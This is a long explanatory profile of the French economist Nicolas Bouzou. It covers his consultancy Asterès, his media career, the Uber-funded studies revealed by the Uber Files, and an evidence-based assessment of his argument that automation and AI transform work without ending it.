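# Nicolas Bouzou: French economist, founder of Asterès and public commentator

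## Who is Nicolas Bouzou, and how did he become a public economist?

Nicolas Bouzou, born in 1976 in Boulogne-Billancourt on the edge of Paris, is a French economist, essayist and businessman. He directs Asterès, the Paris economic consultancy he founded in 2006, and has written about twenty books. The French public knows him mainly from radio and television, where he comments on growth figures, budgets, and pension and labour market reforms. He calls himself a liberal, which in France means someone who favours free markets, lower public spending and lighter regulation.

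Outside France, Bouzou's name comes up for two reasons. In 2022 the Guardian reported, based on leaked internal documents called the Uber Files, that Uber had paid for one of his studies. In debates about artificial intelligence and jobs, he is associated with the view, set out in a 2017 book, that machines change work without ending it. Little information about him is available in English. FEE's *Nicolas Bouzou*, his author page at an American free-market foundation, describes him only as an economist who runs a consulting firm in Paris.

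Most of the longer accounts of Bouzou's career come from organisations that publish him, host him or sell his lectures, and he or his office probably supplied much of the wording. They are decent evidence for posts and dates but poor evidence for how much his work mattered. FCE France's *Nicolas BOUZOU*, a mid-2013 biography on the site of an association of women who run businesses, gives his fields as growth, economic policy, territorial organisation and health. London Speaker Bureau, which markets him to conference organisers, lists the same four in the same order. The two differ on his lectures, however. FCE France credited him with about a hundred a year, and the speaker bureau with "hundreds".

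### From finance graduate to consultant

Bouzou studied at Paris-Dauphine, a university known for economics and management, and at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political science, and he holds a master's degree in finance. Little is known about his work before 2006, when he founded Asterès at 29 or 30. No earlier employer appears in the biographies published by FCE France, the speaker bureau or later hosts, though he could have done several years of salaried work by then.

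Asterès sells economic studies, and by 2013 its clients included local authorities, large companies and governments, according to FCE France. The firm treats public visibility as part of the job. Its own presentation, *Cabinet d'études économiques*, says its economists produce quantitative research and also contribute to intellectual life through books, articles and conferences. Bouzou has combined consulting and public commentary from the start. The firm gives him a title and a staff to draw on as a commentator, and his public profile presumably makes it better known.

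In France, anyone may call himself an economist, with or without a degree in the subject. The CAE, the council of economists that advises the French government, contrasts the profession with medicine, law and architecture, which require a diploma and membership of a professional body. Bouzou has relevant degrees, but his biographers mention no doctorate or academic research, and his standing rests on consulting, books and broadcasting. He is a public economist in the sense that he explains and judges economic policy for a general audience, rather than testing hypotheses for other economists.

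In 2013, though, he was director of studies and a teacher on the MBA at the law and management school of Paris-Panthéon-Assas, a university best known for law. Kyiv Post's *Nicolas Bouzou*, a contributor's biography, describes him as a lecturer on that programme and mentions a book of February 2024 as his latest, so he was probably still teaching there that year. London Speaker Bureau calls him a "professor of economics", but "lecturer" is safer. "Professor" is misleading for a French reader, since a full university professorship in France is normally a civil-service rank that scholars reach well after a doctorate.

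### Councils, circles and a festival

His only advisory post with the French government was on the Conseil d'analyse de la société, where he sat in 2010 and 2011. The prime minister had set up this council, which was separate from the similarly named CAE, to give advice on social questions. In the same period he began writing with Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister. They published a book on youth policy, and another in 2019 on how to prepare children for the future.

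Bouzou also belonged to groups that connected him with business leaders and politicians who shared his outlook. By 2013 he was vice-president of the Cercle Turgot, which brings together heads of large companies and political figures. He also created the Cercle de Belém, a think tank for European intellectuals whom London Speaker Bureau describes as progressive and liberal. In 2017 he became chief economist of a Franco-German committee for the cultural and creative industries. His hosts in 2024 and 2026 list none of these three roles, so older biographies that mention them may be out of date.

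The Rencontres de l'Avenir ("Meetings of the Future"), an annual public event in Saint-Raphaël on the Riviera, have lasted longer. Speakers there debate economics, geopolitics and ideas. The event began in 2018 with Bouzou as its president, and the 2019 edition drew more than 10,000 people and about thirty speakers over three days. IEDM's *Nicolas Bouzou*, an author page that the Montreal Economic Institute (IEDM in French) had online in March 2026, gives a more recent count of 12,000 people and 60 speakers. Some accounts call the event a think tank, but it seems closer to a municipal festival of ideas, with Bouzou as its public face. Esterel Côte d'Azur's *Les rencontres de Saint-Raphael*, published by the local tourist office, counted it in 2021 among the gatherings that the town itself had established.

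The Montreal institute, a Canadian think tank that argues for free markets, lists him as an associate researcher. His other visible roles in 2026 are directing Asterès, presiding over the Saint-Raphaël event and working in the media. According to Kyiv Post, the French president made him a knight of the Ordre national du Mérite, the second of France's national orders, during the Covid-19 crisis.

### Press and broadcasting

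Bouzou was on the air before he was well known. In an article from around the time of the financial crisis, whose opening appears on Finance & Gestion's *Nicolas Bouzou* page, he mentions a fellow debater from BFM Radio, a business station. He later reached a larger audience on Canal+, a national television channel, where he presented an economics slot every morning on the breakfast show *La Matinale*.

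His biographers tend to run all his outlets together in one sentence, so that a weekly column looks the same as an article every few months. Set apart and dated as far as the record allows, they look like this:

| Outlet | What he did there | When |
|---|---|---|
| BFM Radio | Took part in debates | Around 2009 |
| Canal+ | Daily economics slot on *La Matinale* | 2011 to 2013 |
| *Team Toussaint*, a news programme | Economic commentary | 2013 to 2014 |
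| *Le Figaro* and *Les Échos*, daily newspapers | Articles, with no fixed column | By 2013 |
| Europe 1 (radio) and LCI (television news) | Regular commentator | 2024; absent from the 2026 list |
| *L'Express*, a weekly magazine | Weekly column | By 2024; current in 2026 |
| Radio Classique | Commentator | Current in 2026 |
| BFM TV, a news channel | Weekly analysis of economic news | Current in 2026 |

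The 2026 entries rely on an undated IEDM text, so he may have changed stations since it was written. Biographers exaggerate the newspaper entries most often. In 2013, FCE France said more modestly that he regularly wrote articles for the press, "notably" in *Le Figaro* and *Les Échos*. Other sources call him a "regular contributor" to both, as well as to the *Financial Times* and the Geneva daily *Le Temps*. His own column is in *L'Express*.

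He also appears on panel shows such as *C dans l'air* on France 5 and *28 minutes* on Arte. When Marie Visot profiled him for *Le Figaro* in September 2016, her headline called him an "économiste touche-à-tout", an economist who turns his hand to everything. She described him as a regular guest on programmes in need of commentary and remarked on his way of explaining complicated subjects. Her description is probably the best short account of how he became a public figure. He was available, clear and willing to speak about hospitals one week and share prices the next, and he did not owe his prominence to a single discovery or government post.

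His most successful book, *La Comédie (in)humaine* (2018), attacks modern management and has little to do with economics in the narrow sense. He wrote it with the philosopher Julia de Funès, and it sold more than 50,000 copies. They argue that companies demand initiative from their staff but stifle it with procedures, reporting and meetings, and that companies offer table football and "chief happiness officers" instead of a purpose. The book ends with fifteen proposals, including scrapping time clocks, halving the hours spent in meetings, allowing more work from home and abolishing the ethics charter.

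### What "liberal" means in his case

In the introduction to that book, Bouzou and de Funès write, "We are liberals and we love free enterprise", and insist that they criticise companies in order to defend them. But they blame the control of employees on fear of risk and a lack of trust, and have little to say about shareholders, whose demand for predictable returns is one reason managers measure everything. Most of the companies they present as well run, such as the retailers Decathlon and Leroy Merlin, did not depend on the stock market for their money.

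His economic liberalism is older than the book and more conventional. In the *Petit précis d'économie appliquée* (2007), a manual of economics for "pragmatic citizens", he argued that France's weak growth was structural, because an all-powerful state regulates too much and penalises people who create wealth. According to London Speaker Bureau, the manual won the 2008 Turgot prize, which is named after the royal minister who freed the French grain trade in the 1770s and whom French liberals still claim as an ancestor.

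Bouzou argued in *Finance & Gestion*, apparently mostly between 2009 and 2011, that European welfare states had reached the end of a cycle. Governments could not keep borrowing to cover an ever larger share of their running costs and social benefits. He therefore thought austerity was necessary, although he disliked the gloomy vocabulary and would have preferred to speak of putting the public finances in order. During the banking crisis, he wrote that plans to raise public spending were "not unjustified" because the value of financial assets and property was collapsing worldwide. But he opposed permanent borrowing, so he called for lower spending and fewer civil servants.

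He has also argued for lower taxes on companies and the wealthy. He wanted to abolish the solidarity tax on wealth, an annual tax on large fortunes, and to sharply increase income-tax deductions for people who invest in small and medium-sized firms. Both proposals would leave more private money available to invest in business. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron's government replaced the wealth tax with a tax on real estate alone. This exempted shares and other financial assets, which was much of what Bouzou had asked for.

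He also backed Macron's reform of the labour code in September 2017. The reform gave employers more room to negotiate within the company and capped the damages that courts could award for unfair dismissal. But Bouzou thought it could bring down mass unemployment only if a very large effort in vocational training went with it, because new jobs would help little if the unemployed lacked the skills to do them.

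On pensions, he instead argued that the Macron government's reform was redistributive, because high earners would lose by it and people in insecure jobs would gain. He concluded, "It's a left-wing reform!" This responds to the standard French complaint that liberal reforms serve people who are already comfortable. The argument may work for pensions, where anyone can calculate who gains and who loses, but it doesn't work for abolishing the wealth tax, which benefits the rich first, almost by definition. The case for abolition has to rest on the later effects of investment on everyone else, which are much harder to show.

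Bouzou also favours enterprise over administration in health care. In June 2019 he said that the hospitals of the future would need "bold entrepreneurs, rather than prudent managers" in charge. He is socially liberal on family questions, unlike many conservatives who would agree with him about taxes. In a 2020 book on love and the family, he defended same-sex marriage, medically assisted reproduction and what he calls ethical surrogacy.

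### The crash that did not come in 2019

In 2019, Bouzou announced, "we will suffer a violent stock market crash", and added that this was almost certain, with a probability close to 100%. The date and probability make this forecast easier to assess than most on-air commentary. However, the quotation circulates without a reference to the programme or article it came from, so it lacks his definition of a crash and any qualification he may have attached.

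The forecast was wrong under any plausible definition. The CAC 40, the index of forty large companies listed in Paris, gained about 26% over the year. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *An Epic Stock Market Crash Is Looming, Analysts Warn* (2019), which warned of a crash in 2020, put the rise of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at nearly 30% by late December.

Others shared Bouzou's worry. The French market regulator named a market correction and high debt as the two main vulnerabilities for the year (AMF, *The Autorité des marchés financiers publishes its 2019 markets and risk outlook*, 2019). In October the newspaper L'Humanité (2019) introduced a debate by noting that many economists were warning of an imminent financial crisis. One of the participants, the economist Véronique Riches-Flores, replied that the ingredients of a major crisis, potentially worse than that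 of 2008, could well be in place. She and the regulator both left open the possibility that nothing would happen, but Bouzou did not. He deserves some credit for saying something that could turn out false, which commentators often avoid.

Still, Bouzou's forecast was badly wrong more in its confidence than in its direction. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who had given a crash in 2019 a 50% chance would score 0.25. If "close to 100%" means 99%, Bouzou scores 0.98, and the worst possible score is 1.

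A pandemic set off the CAC 40's fall of more than a third between mid-February and mid-March 2020. Since the pandemic played no part in anyone's reasoning about share prices in 2019, the fall doesn't show that he was right but a little early. An investor who sold in January 2019 on his word would also have missed the whole of that year's rise.

One missed forecast doesn't show how accurate his forecasts are in general, but it does suggest that he is more cautious in his writing than in his quotable remarks. In *Finance & Gestion* he tied his warnings to named indicators, such as the national statistics office's business-climate survey, and wrote that France "could" see a "slight" contraction in the fourth quarter. In an undated piece there, he also asked readers "Can we trust them?" about economists who were predicting a financial tsunami worse than 2008.

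## How does Asterès work, and what did the Uber study reveal?

On 6 April 2023 Bouzou described Asterès under oath to a National Assembly committee investigating Uber's lobbying in France. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), he is the main shareholder and the firm has seven employees, five of them full-time researchers. It completes about forty studies a year for about forty clients, with some eight under way at once. An average study therefore takes about ten weeks, which is enough time to gather existing statistics and build a model on them, but rarely enough for fieldwork.

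Asterès's clients are companies and trade federations, which approach the firm first in 99% of cases. Some want a confidential answer to a strategic question, while others want a study for public relations or lobbying. The firm was open about this in its *Indice urbain du partage 2016* (2017), an index of sharing in cities. Companies regularly hire it before they lobby, especially ahead of budget debates, and it may then produce work "demonstrating" that a measure would harm them economically.

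The same document sets out an ethics charter, under which clients must accept that Asterès cannot commit to a result before doing the work. But a company that orders a study of the harm a new tax would do already has a good idea that the study will find harm, even if it doesn't know how much.

Studies meant for publication go through much the same stages. The client describes the subject and signs a contract and the charter. The researchers collect mostly public data and ask the client for information only the client has. They estimate the effects and write their conclusions. Following Bouzou's two rules of transparency, they name the funder and the sources in the published text. The firm may then present the results to journalists or members of parliament. Bouzou told the committee that he would like to hold more press conferences.

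### How a model produced 39,000 jobs

Asterès has worked for Uber at least twice. The leaked documents concern a January 2016 study, but the later *L'impact socio-économique d'Uber* (2022) shows Asterès' method better because it sets out the calculations step by step. The economists Alice Bouleau and Charles-Antoine Schwerer wrote it for Uber France and concluded that Uber's rides and meal deliveries together brought France €1.2 billion in turnover and 38,960 full-time-equivalent jobs in 2019.

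Bouleau and Schwerer used public data. The most important source was a 2016 survey of passengers that the transport research firm 6t carried out for ADEME, the French environment agency. Some of the data was not independent of the client, however. They took the average taxi fare from a 2015 survey of Uber users that 6t had done for Uber.

They estimated that Uber's passengers took 64 million trips in 2019. In the ADEME survey, passengers said that 78% of their trips in private-hire cars (VTCs, in the French abbreviation) could have gone by other transport at the same hour, and another 13% at a different hour. They would have given up only 9% altogether. So Uber created about 6 million trips and took 58 million from other modes, half of them from public transport and about a third from taxis. From there the calculation for rides runs as follows:

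| Step | Turnover | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with Uber | +€1,300m | +25,000 |
| Losses in other transport | −€430m | −30 |
| Extra spending in other sectors, such as restaurants and car insurance | +€335m | +710 |
| Changes in what passengers and drivers can afford elsewhere | −€340m | −1,520 |
| Net effect | +€865m | +24,160 |

The result depends most on a choice made in the second row. Bouleau and Schwerer modelled a loss of 5,590 jobs, nearly all in taxis, but decided not to count it. They reasoned that prefects, the state's local representatives, decide how many taxis may operate, so extra passengers would not lead anyone to hire extra drivers. They added that taxis were already saturated.

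This argument is reasonable for the short run, but Bouzou told the committee the following year that the number of taxis had tended to rise since VTCs appeared, so the limit does change. Asterès also deducted the taxis' lost fares from turnover but did not deduct their lost jobs from employment. Deducting those jobs lowers the total for rides and meals by 14%, to 33,370.

I find the turnover figure harder to accept than the jobs figure.

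Bouleau and Schwerer attributed the whole €870 million net gain in transport to trips that Uber created, but the 6 million new trips, at an average of €20, come to only €120 million. The other €750 million or so is the extra that passengers paid for trips they could have made some other way. They may have had good value for it in comfort and time, but they could not save that money or spend it on something else.

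The meal-delivery figures should also be read with care. Asterès estimated that for every €100 spent on Uber Eats, customers would otherwise have spent €30 in restaurants, and that most of the meals replaced supermarket food cooked at home. Delivering a meal takes more labour than selling groceries, so the model adds jobs when spending shifts from groceries to delivery. It does not measure the quality of those jobs. Bouleau and Schwerer left out whether drivers and couriers should count as employees, the most expensive question Uber faced in France, because courts and the European Commission were still dealing with it.

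Still, anyone can do this arithmetic because Asterès published its assumptions, including the 5,590 jobs it left out. This supports Bouzou's claim that his firm's work is open to challenge, although readers who see only the total in a news item cannot check it this way.

### The €10,000 commission

Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, provided the Uber Files, which cover 2013 to 2017. In July 2022 the Guardian used them to report that Uber staff had discussed a quick €10,000 commission for Bouzou. The staff valued his ability to reach the mainstream media and thought working through a think tank would add credibility. By comparison, Uber's arrangement with the academic economist Augustin Landier, who wrote a study with David Thesmar, was worth €100,000.

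Bouzou's study appeared in January 2016 as *Uber: une innovation au service de la croissance* ("an innovation in the service of growth"). He gave the committee the contract and the invoice for €10,000 before tax. By his account, the study first explained the rise of platforms as "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for new firms and methods displacing old ones. It then estimated how many jobs VTCs might bring, by comparison with large cities abroad, and ended with proposals for regulation.

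As proof of independence, Bouzou pointed to passages that went against Uber's interests. The study called for tighter regulation of platforms to shrink the undeclared economy, and for an end to Uber's tax avoidance. It also proposed that only taxis be allowed to pick up passengers in the street and use bus lanes, and that UberPop, a service with unlicensed drivers, become ordinary Uber so that drivers paid social contributions. The passage on tax was awkward for Uber, but some of the other proposals would have changed little, because the company had already suspended UberPop in France in July 2015 and the law already reserved street hailing for taxis.

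The study's general direction has held up fairly well. Institut Sapiens' *Transport public particulier de personnes à l'ère des plateformes et du VTC* (2026) put the number of active platform drivers at 26,000 in 2017 and 71,000 in 2024. The economist François Lévêque told L'Express (2022), the magazine that now carries Bouzou's column, that Uber had mostly enlarged the market and had very probably created jobs on balance. But the committee's final report, which the Assemblée nationale published in July 2023, includes the heading "No job creation". The rise in driver numbers doesn't show who is right, because some of the drivers would have found other work.

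### Charge and reply

Bouzou told the Guardian that the report did not claim to be academic and declared its funding. He also said that unreliable client data is a major risk for his firm and that he does not frame reports to suit clients' marketing.

The first two points are sound. At the hearing, the committee's chair read out the study's preamble, which states that Uber France requested and paid for the work and that the study used its data. The clause on independence predates the leak. Bouzou quoted it from the Uber contract, and Asterès had printed it in almost the same words by 2017.

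MacGann had testified that Uber carefully selected the data it gave to Bouzou, Landier, Thesmar and others so that the results matched what it had ordered. Bouzou replied that he cannot verify a client's figures, that a company would be "suicidal" to supply false ones, and that he therefore uses as few as possible. His point about false figures does not answer MacGann's charge, because selected figures can all be true. Béatrice Roullaud, a member of the committee, told Landier that it is easy to lack objectivity by presenting only part of the information. However, MacGann named no figure that Uber had held back from Asterès, and the 2016 study seems to have relied on company data much less than Landier's did.

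The claim about framing is the weakest part of the reply. Bouzou testified that Uber had asked for an analysis that emphasized creative destruction. That framing makes taxi drivers' losses look like a normal part of progress. An economist who started from drivers' incomes or traffic congestion could have used equally accurate figures and left a different impression. The titles of both Uber studies also sound promotional. The subtitle of the 2022 study describes the company as "a growth lever" for France.

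The leaked messages are good evidence of what Uber wanted. At MacGann's hearing, the chair of the Assemblée nationale committee summed up the reported strategy as using well-known economists to tell politicians that Uber was an opportunity for jobs, consumers and growth. The messages do not show that Bouzou changed a result, and Uber hardly needed him to, since a company can get a helpful study from an honest economist by choosing one who already agrees with it. Bouzou told the committee that, as a liberal, he had been "very favourable" to opening the market, and his earlier writing supports this.

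Uber was not alone in paying for research. A French taxi lobby commissioned a report that concluded Paris had too many taxis and VTCs. Darbéra (2016), in *Y a-t-il trop de taxis et de VTC à Paris ?*, found the report's arguments biased and the sources of its statistics impossible to verify. The sources of the statistics in Asterès' 2022 study are much easier to verify.

### What disclosure leaves open

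No one has shown that Bouzou broke a rule. Transparency International France's *Commission d'enquête Uber Files* (2023) found nothing illegal in the revelations, but its reasoning concerned contacts between lobbyists and a minister, not the economists. Danielle Simonnet, the left-wing member who wrote the committee's report, told Landier that his practices were legal but ethically questionable.

The size of a fee also matters. Uber paid the American economist Alan Krueger $100,000 for a 2016 study, and another economist told Axios that such a payment "is not trivial and is relevant". Bouzou's €10,000 is a much weaker reason to bend a result. Forty such fees a year would total €400,000, hardly enough to pay seven people in Paris, so the Uber job was probably one of the firm's cheaper ones. The hope of further work is a stronger incentive than any single fee, and Uber later hired the firm again.

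Access to data can also tie researchers to a company, as ProMarket noted about academics to whom Uber offered exclusive use of its records. This applies less to Asterès, which works mainly from public data but depends on its clients for income. Bouzou said that he would drop a client who insisted on different conclusions, and that he has done so before. That is to his credit, but it also means that some inconvenient findings may never reach the public.

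His media commentary is harder to deal with, because few television viewers will open a study and see the declaration in its preamble. Bouzou's contract with Uber allowed him to present the work to the press and to members of parliament, and he presented it to parliamentarians in Geneva, where taxis and VTCs were in a similar dispute. He said he was presenting his work, not lobbying. The distinction made little difference to Uber, whose staff had wanted him partly for his reach.

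The rule of naming the funder also doesn't cover confidential studies, because it can apply only to work that the firm publishes. Viewers who hear Bouzou discuss an industry cannot know whether any of that year's forty clients belong to it. After the leak, an expert quoted by Times Higher Education advised academics to report their corporate consulting to their universities. Bouzou's main employer is his own firm, so the equivalent would be to tell broadcasters, before he goes on air, which clients have a stake in the subject.

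## How did AI become central to his writing, and does his argument about work hold?

Bouzou's books about technology also draw on creative destruction, the idea that framed the Uber study. In 2013 he published *On entend l'arbre tomber mais pas la forêt pousser* ("You can hear the tree falling but not the forest growing"). Job losses are easy to notice because a factory closes on a particular day, while new jobs appear a few at a time and in other places. He wrote about robots and AI later, as new examples of an idea he already believed. AI is probably less central to his work than his reputation abroad suggests.

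### From innovation to artificial intelligence

In *L'innovation sauvera le monde* ("Innovation will save the world", 2016), Bouzou recommended what he called conservative progressivism: accepting economic change while keeping family, classical culture and beauty. He wanted children to learn Greek and Latin as well as coding. He also wanted at least one firm limit on technology, a ban on parents choosing their baby's eye colour. The book's premise that salaried employment was gradually giving way to self-employment has held up poorly in France, where nearly nine workers in ten are still employees.

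Robots and AI became prominent in Bouzou's writing with *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* ("Work is the future of man", 2017), which contains his argument about jobs. In *Sagesse et folie du monde qui vient* ("Wisdom and folly of the world to come", 2019), he and Luc Ferry discussed how adults should prepare themselves and their children for the future.

By *La civilisation de la peur* (2024), Bouzou was writing about fear in general. He blames the media, social networks and defeatist intellectuals for a catastrophism that feeds populism. He thinks that by 2050 work will probably be less arduous, a large part of the population will live to 100 in good health, and humanity will have slowed global warming. This is techno-optimism, the view that new technology generally makes people better off over time. These predictions are much vaguer than his 2019 crash forecast, so they will be harder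 to prove wrong. The publisher's summary does not mention AI.

Bouzou has no well-known position on the European Union's AI Act or on AI safety, meaning whether people can control advanced systems and prevent their misuse. He has written a weekly column through most of the generative AI boom, so he has probably touched on both. His optimism about jobs does not show his view of either, since someone can expect plenty of work and still worry about losing control of AI. In the 2024 book he accepts that justified fear can protect people, which leaves open whether he would consider fear of advanced AI justified.

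### The 2017 argument

The writer Nicolas Jutzet, now vice-director of a Swiss free-market institute, reviewed the 2017 book at length in *A full employment society is essential* (2018). He agrees with Bouzou so thoroughly that it is often hard to tell whose opinion he is giving. The main argument is that people have always feared machines, as the British textile workers who broke looms did, but each time work changed rather than vanished. Heavily robotised countries such as Denmark, Germany and South Korea are close to full employment, so governments should train people for the new jobs. Jutzet adds that they should not tax robots, or pay everyone a basic income on the assumption that jobs will run out.

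The history begins with the emperor Tiberius, who reigned from 14 to 37 AD. A craftsman showed him glass that did not break when it hit the floor, and Tiberius suppressed the invention for fear that it would devalue bronze, silver and gold. This is a poor first example because Tiberius was not worried about jobs, and because the story may not be true. Pliny the Elder, one of the Roman writers who passed it on, said it was more widespread than certain.

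The nineteenth-century cases are better, but the workers involved were not simply ignorant of progress. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in England from 1811, were often fighting over wages and shoddy goods. Jutzet writes that the *canuts*, the silk weavers of Lyon, tried to destroy the machines, but their revolt of 1831 was over a minimum price for their cloth. Both groups had reason to worry about pay. Later generations were much better off, as Bouzou would point out, but in the first decades of the century British output per worker rose while real wages barely moved, a period the economic historian Robert Allen calls "Engels' pause".

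Jutzet cites International Labour Office figures on whether work vanished. World unemployment was 6.4% in 2000 and 5.8% in 2016, while the workforce grew from 2.8 to 3.4 billion. About 580 million more people were therefore in work, and about 18 million more were unemployed. The figures rule out a worldwide collapse of work, but they are weak evidence of how robots affect employment, because much of the growth came in countries that had few robots.

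Stronger support comes from a review by economists at the French Treasury, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026). It cites a survey of four decades of research, which concluded that new technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed, and a finding by the American economist David Autor and his co-authors that 60% of workers today have jobs that did not exist in 1940. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk within a decade or so, but the mass losses that many readers expected never came.

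Working hours did shrink, however. Chopard and colleagues note that productivity gains have historically come with shorter hours, so people have taken part of the benefit as free time. Bouzou, by contrast, closes his book hoping that people will want to go on working until they die, "because work keeps death at bay". This is a view about what makes a good life, and employment figures cannot settle it. It also fits poorly with the book he published a year later with Julia de Funès, about offices where procedures and meetings deprive work of its purpose.

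### Robots and full employment

The country comparison is the easiest part of the argument to check. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, publishes the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. (Jutzet writes "per 10,000 inhabitants", which is a slip.) Here are its figures for 2016, the year before the book, beside unemployment rates rounded to the nearest whole per cent:

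| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 631 | 4% |
| Germany | 309 | 4% |
| Japan | 303 | 3% |
| Sweden | 223 | 7% |
| Denmark | 211 | 6% |
| United States | 189 | 5% |
| Italy | 185 | 12% |
| Spain | 160 | 20% |
| France | 132 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 5% |

Bouzou was right about South Korea and Germany. Denmark is a weaker example, since its unemployment was higher than that of the United States or the United Kingdom, which had fewer robots. Across the ten countries, the rank correlation between more robots and lower unemployment is about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Without the United Kingdom, it is about 0.8. But ten countries is a small sample, so a different ten could give a different figure.

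Britain and Spain fit his argument badly. Britain's robot density was below the world average of 74, yet its unemployment was low. Spain had more than twice Britain's robot density and four times its unemployment rate. Robots had little to do with either result. Spanish unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013 because a housing boom collapsed, and it was still falling in 2016.

Even a perfect correlation between robots and low unemployment would not show that robots create jobs. Low unemployment may instead lead to more robots, because companies buy them when workers are scarce or expensive, and South Korea, Germany and Japan all have ageing populations. A third factor could also explain both. A country with strong car and electronics exporters will own many robots, since those industries use the most, and will probably have low unemployment whether or not the robots helped.

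The comparison refutes the cruder claim that a country with many robots must have high unemployment. To draw any further conclusion, it is better to compare places or firms within one country, because they share the same laws and business cycle.

### How machines can raise the demand for labour

Economists usually separate two effects of automation on employment. The displacement effect occurs when a machine takes over tasks that people did, so the employer needs fewer people for the same output. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper production lowers prices and customers buy more, so the employer needs people for the tasks that machines still cannot do.

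Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how customers respond to price. Suppose AI lets each graphic designer produce 25% more. If wages stay the same, designers' pay is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 20%. If ε is the price elasticity of demand (roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), sales are multiplied by 1.25^ε and the number of designers by 1.25^(ε−1). Employment rises by about 12% if the elasticity is 1.5, falls by about 11% if it is 0.5, and doesn't change if it is 1.

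Chopard and colleagues reproduce estimates of this elasticity from a 2026 report by OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the subject. The estimates are above 1 for graphic designers and software developers but close to 0 for firefighters and chief executives, which means that demand for firefighting, for example, would barely rise if it became cheaper.

Customers who pay less for one thing can also spend the difference on something else, which creates jobs in other industries. This part of the productivity effect corresponds to the forest in Bouzou's 2013 title. The effect is real, but the new jobs may be in another town and require different skills, so the person who lost the old job may gain nothing from it.

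### What French data show

In *Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel tested how robots affected French employment between 1994 and 2014. They compared local labour markets, measuring each area's exposure by combining its initial mix of industries with the number of robots each industry later installed nationally. An area with many car workers therefore counted as heavily exposed. Employment did worse in the more exposed areas, and workers with little education suffered most.

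This finding counts against Bouzou's argument, because it suggests the opposite of his country comparison and rests on a much better method. It does not refute him, though. Comparing areas with one another misses gains that reach the whole country at once, such as cheaper cars. The three economists also blamed poor labour-market and education policies for part of the damage, and Bouzou would surely agree.

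Studies of individual firms seem more favorable to his argument. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) looked at French firms that had adopted AI, mostly before generative AI existed, and found that the effect on employment depended on how firms used it. Employment grew where firms used AI for digital security, for example, and shrank slightly where they used it for administration. According to Chopard and colleagues, AI can support jobs even in occupations where it could do some of the tasks.

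But firms that adopt AI may grow by taking customers from firms that don't. Chopard and colleagues report that adopters create more jobs than they eliminate, and that competitors can lose out. So firm-level results probably make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is, while comparisons between areas probably make it look worse.

The Treasury economists find no clear effect of AI on total employment so far. Of the five recent estimates they list, three show no effect, one for Europe shows no effect or a small gain, and one for the United Kingdom shows a loss. One reason is that only about 20% of companies in the European Union, and 18% in France, used AI in 2025. Employers also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In one survey, 59% of American companies admitted using it to explain hiring freezes.

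Young people are the main exception. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025, though a Danish study found no such effect. The French statistics office, Insee (2026), reported that IT employment was falling on both sides of the Atlantic. In France it fell by 3% in the two years to the end of 2025, as a fall among workers under 30 was only partly offset by a rise among older workers. Insee did not establish that AI was the cause, and a weak economy also hits young workers first. Still, any effect of AI should show up early among them, since junior staff do much of the routine writing and coding that AI now does well.

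### Is training enough?

As Bouzou himself has said, his optimism depends on people being able to move into the new jobs. The evidence suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Bocquet (2026), writing for the CAE, treats the labour market as a network of occupations. Workers move slowly from declining to growing occupations because their skills are of little use in the growing ones. "Bridge occupations", which share skills with both, make the move easier.

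Chopard and colleagues report that Bocquet simulated the widespread adoption of robots in France and found that slow moves between occupations would cut the gains by 40%. The remaining 60% is still a reason to adopt robots, but the loss means that a general call for training is not enough. Training helps if it leads to a job that builds on what the person already knows, and someone has to identify those jobs.

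Training also does little for a graduate whose first job no longer exists. People learn to be senior accountants or programmers largely by being junior ones for a few years. Companies that stop hiring juniors will save money now but may run short of experienced staff later.

### When a machine can do the whole job

Past machines took over only parts of jobs, so people did the rest. A loom could weave but could not design cloth, sell it or repair itself. The productivity effect depends on this, because cheaper output creates work for people only if some tasks still need them. AI agents now complete long professional tasks from start to finish. If an agent can do everything a designer does, lower prices still raise sales, but more agents do the extra work.

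In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, pessimistically compared workers to horses. In an excerpt on the French economics teaching site Melchior, computers and robots are to people what cars and tractors were to horses. New inventions had left horses with plenty to do for thousands of years, so anyone reasoning from history in 1900 would have expected them to stay in work. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades and vote for governments that share out the gains. But the comparison does show that a long run of false alarms is weaker evidence than Bouzou's argument needs, because the earlier machines could do less than today's.

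According to Jutzet, Bouzou's answer in 2017 was comparative advantage, meaning that people should concentrate on whatever they do relatively best. That included artistic creation, care, work with a lot of social contact, and anything that needs good hand-eye coordination. The last item relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things any child can do, such as picking up an unfamiliar object, are hard for machines. The point about coordination has held up fairly well, since roofers and caretakers are still among the workers least exposed to AI. The inclusion of artistic creation has not, nor has the review's remark that a machine can hardly think up a joke.

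Comparative advantage is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In theory, people will always have some work worth doing, even if machines are better at everything, as long as machines are not free and unlimited. But the theory does not guarantee that this work will pay enough to live on. Horses had a comparative advantage too, yet the value of their work fell below the cost of their feed. Jutzet also refers to "weak" artificial intelligence, meaning systems built for narrow tasks. The 2017 argument was about those systems and is fairly convincing for them, but it does not cover systems that can do most of an occupation.

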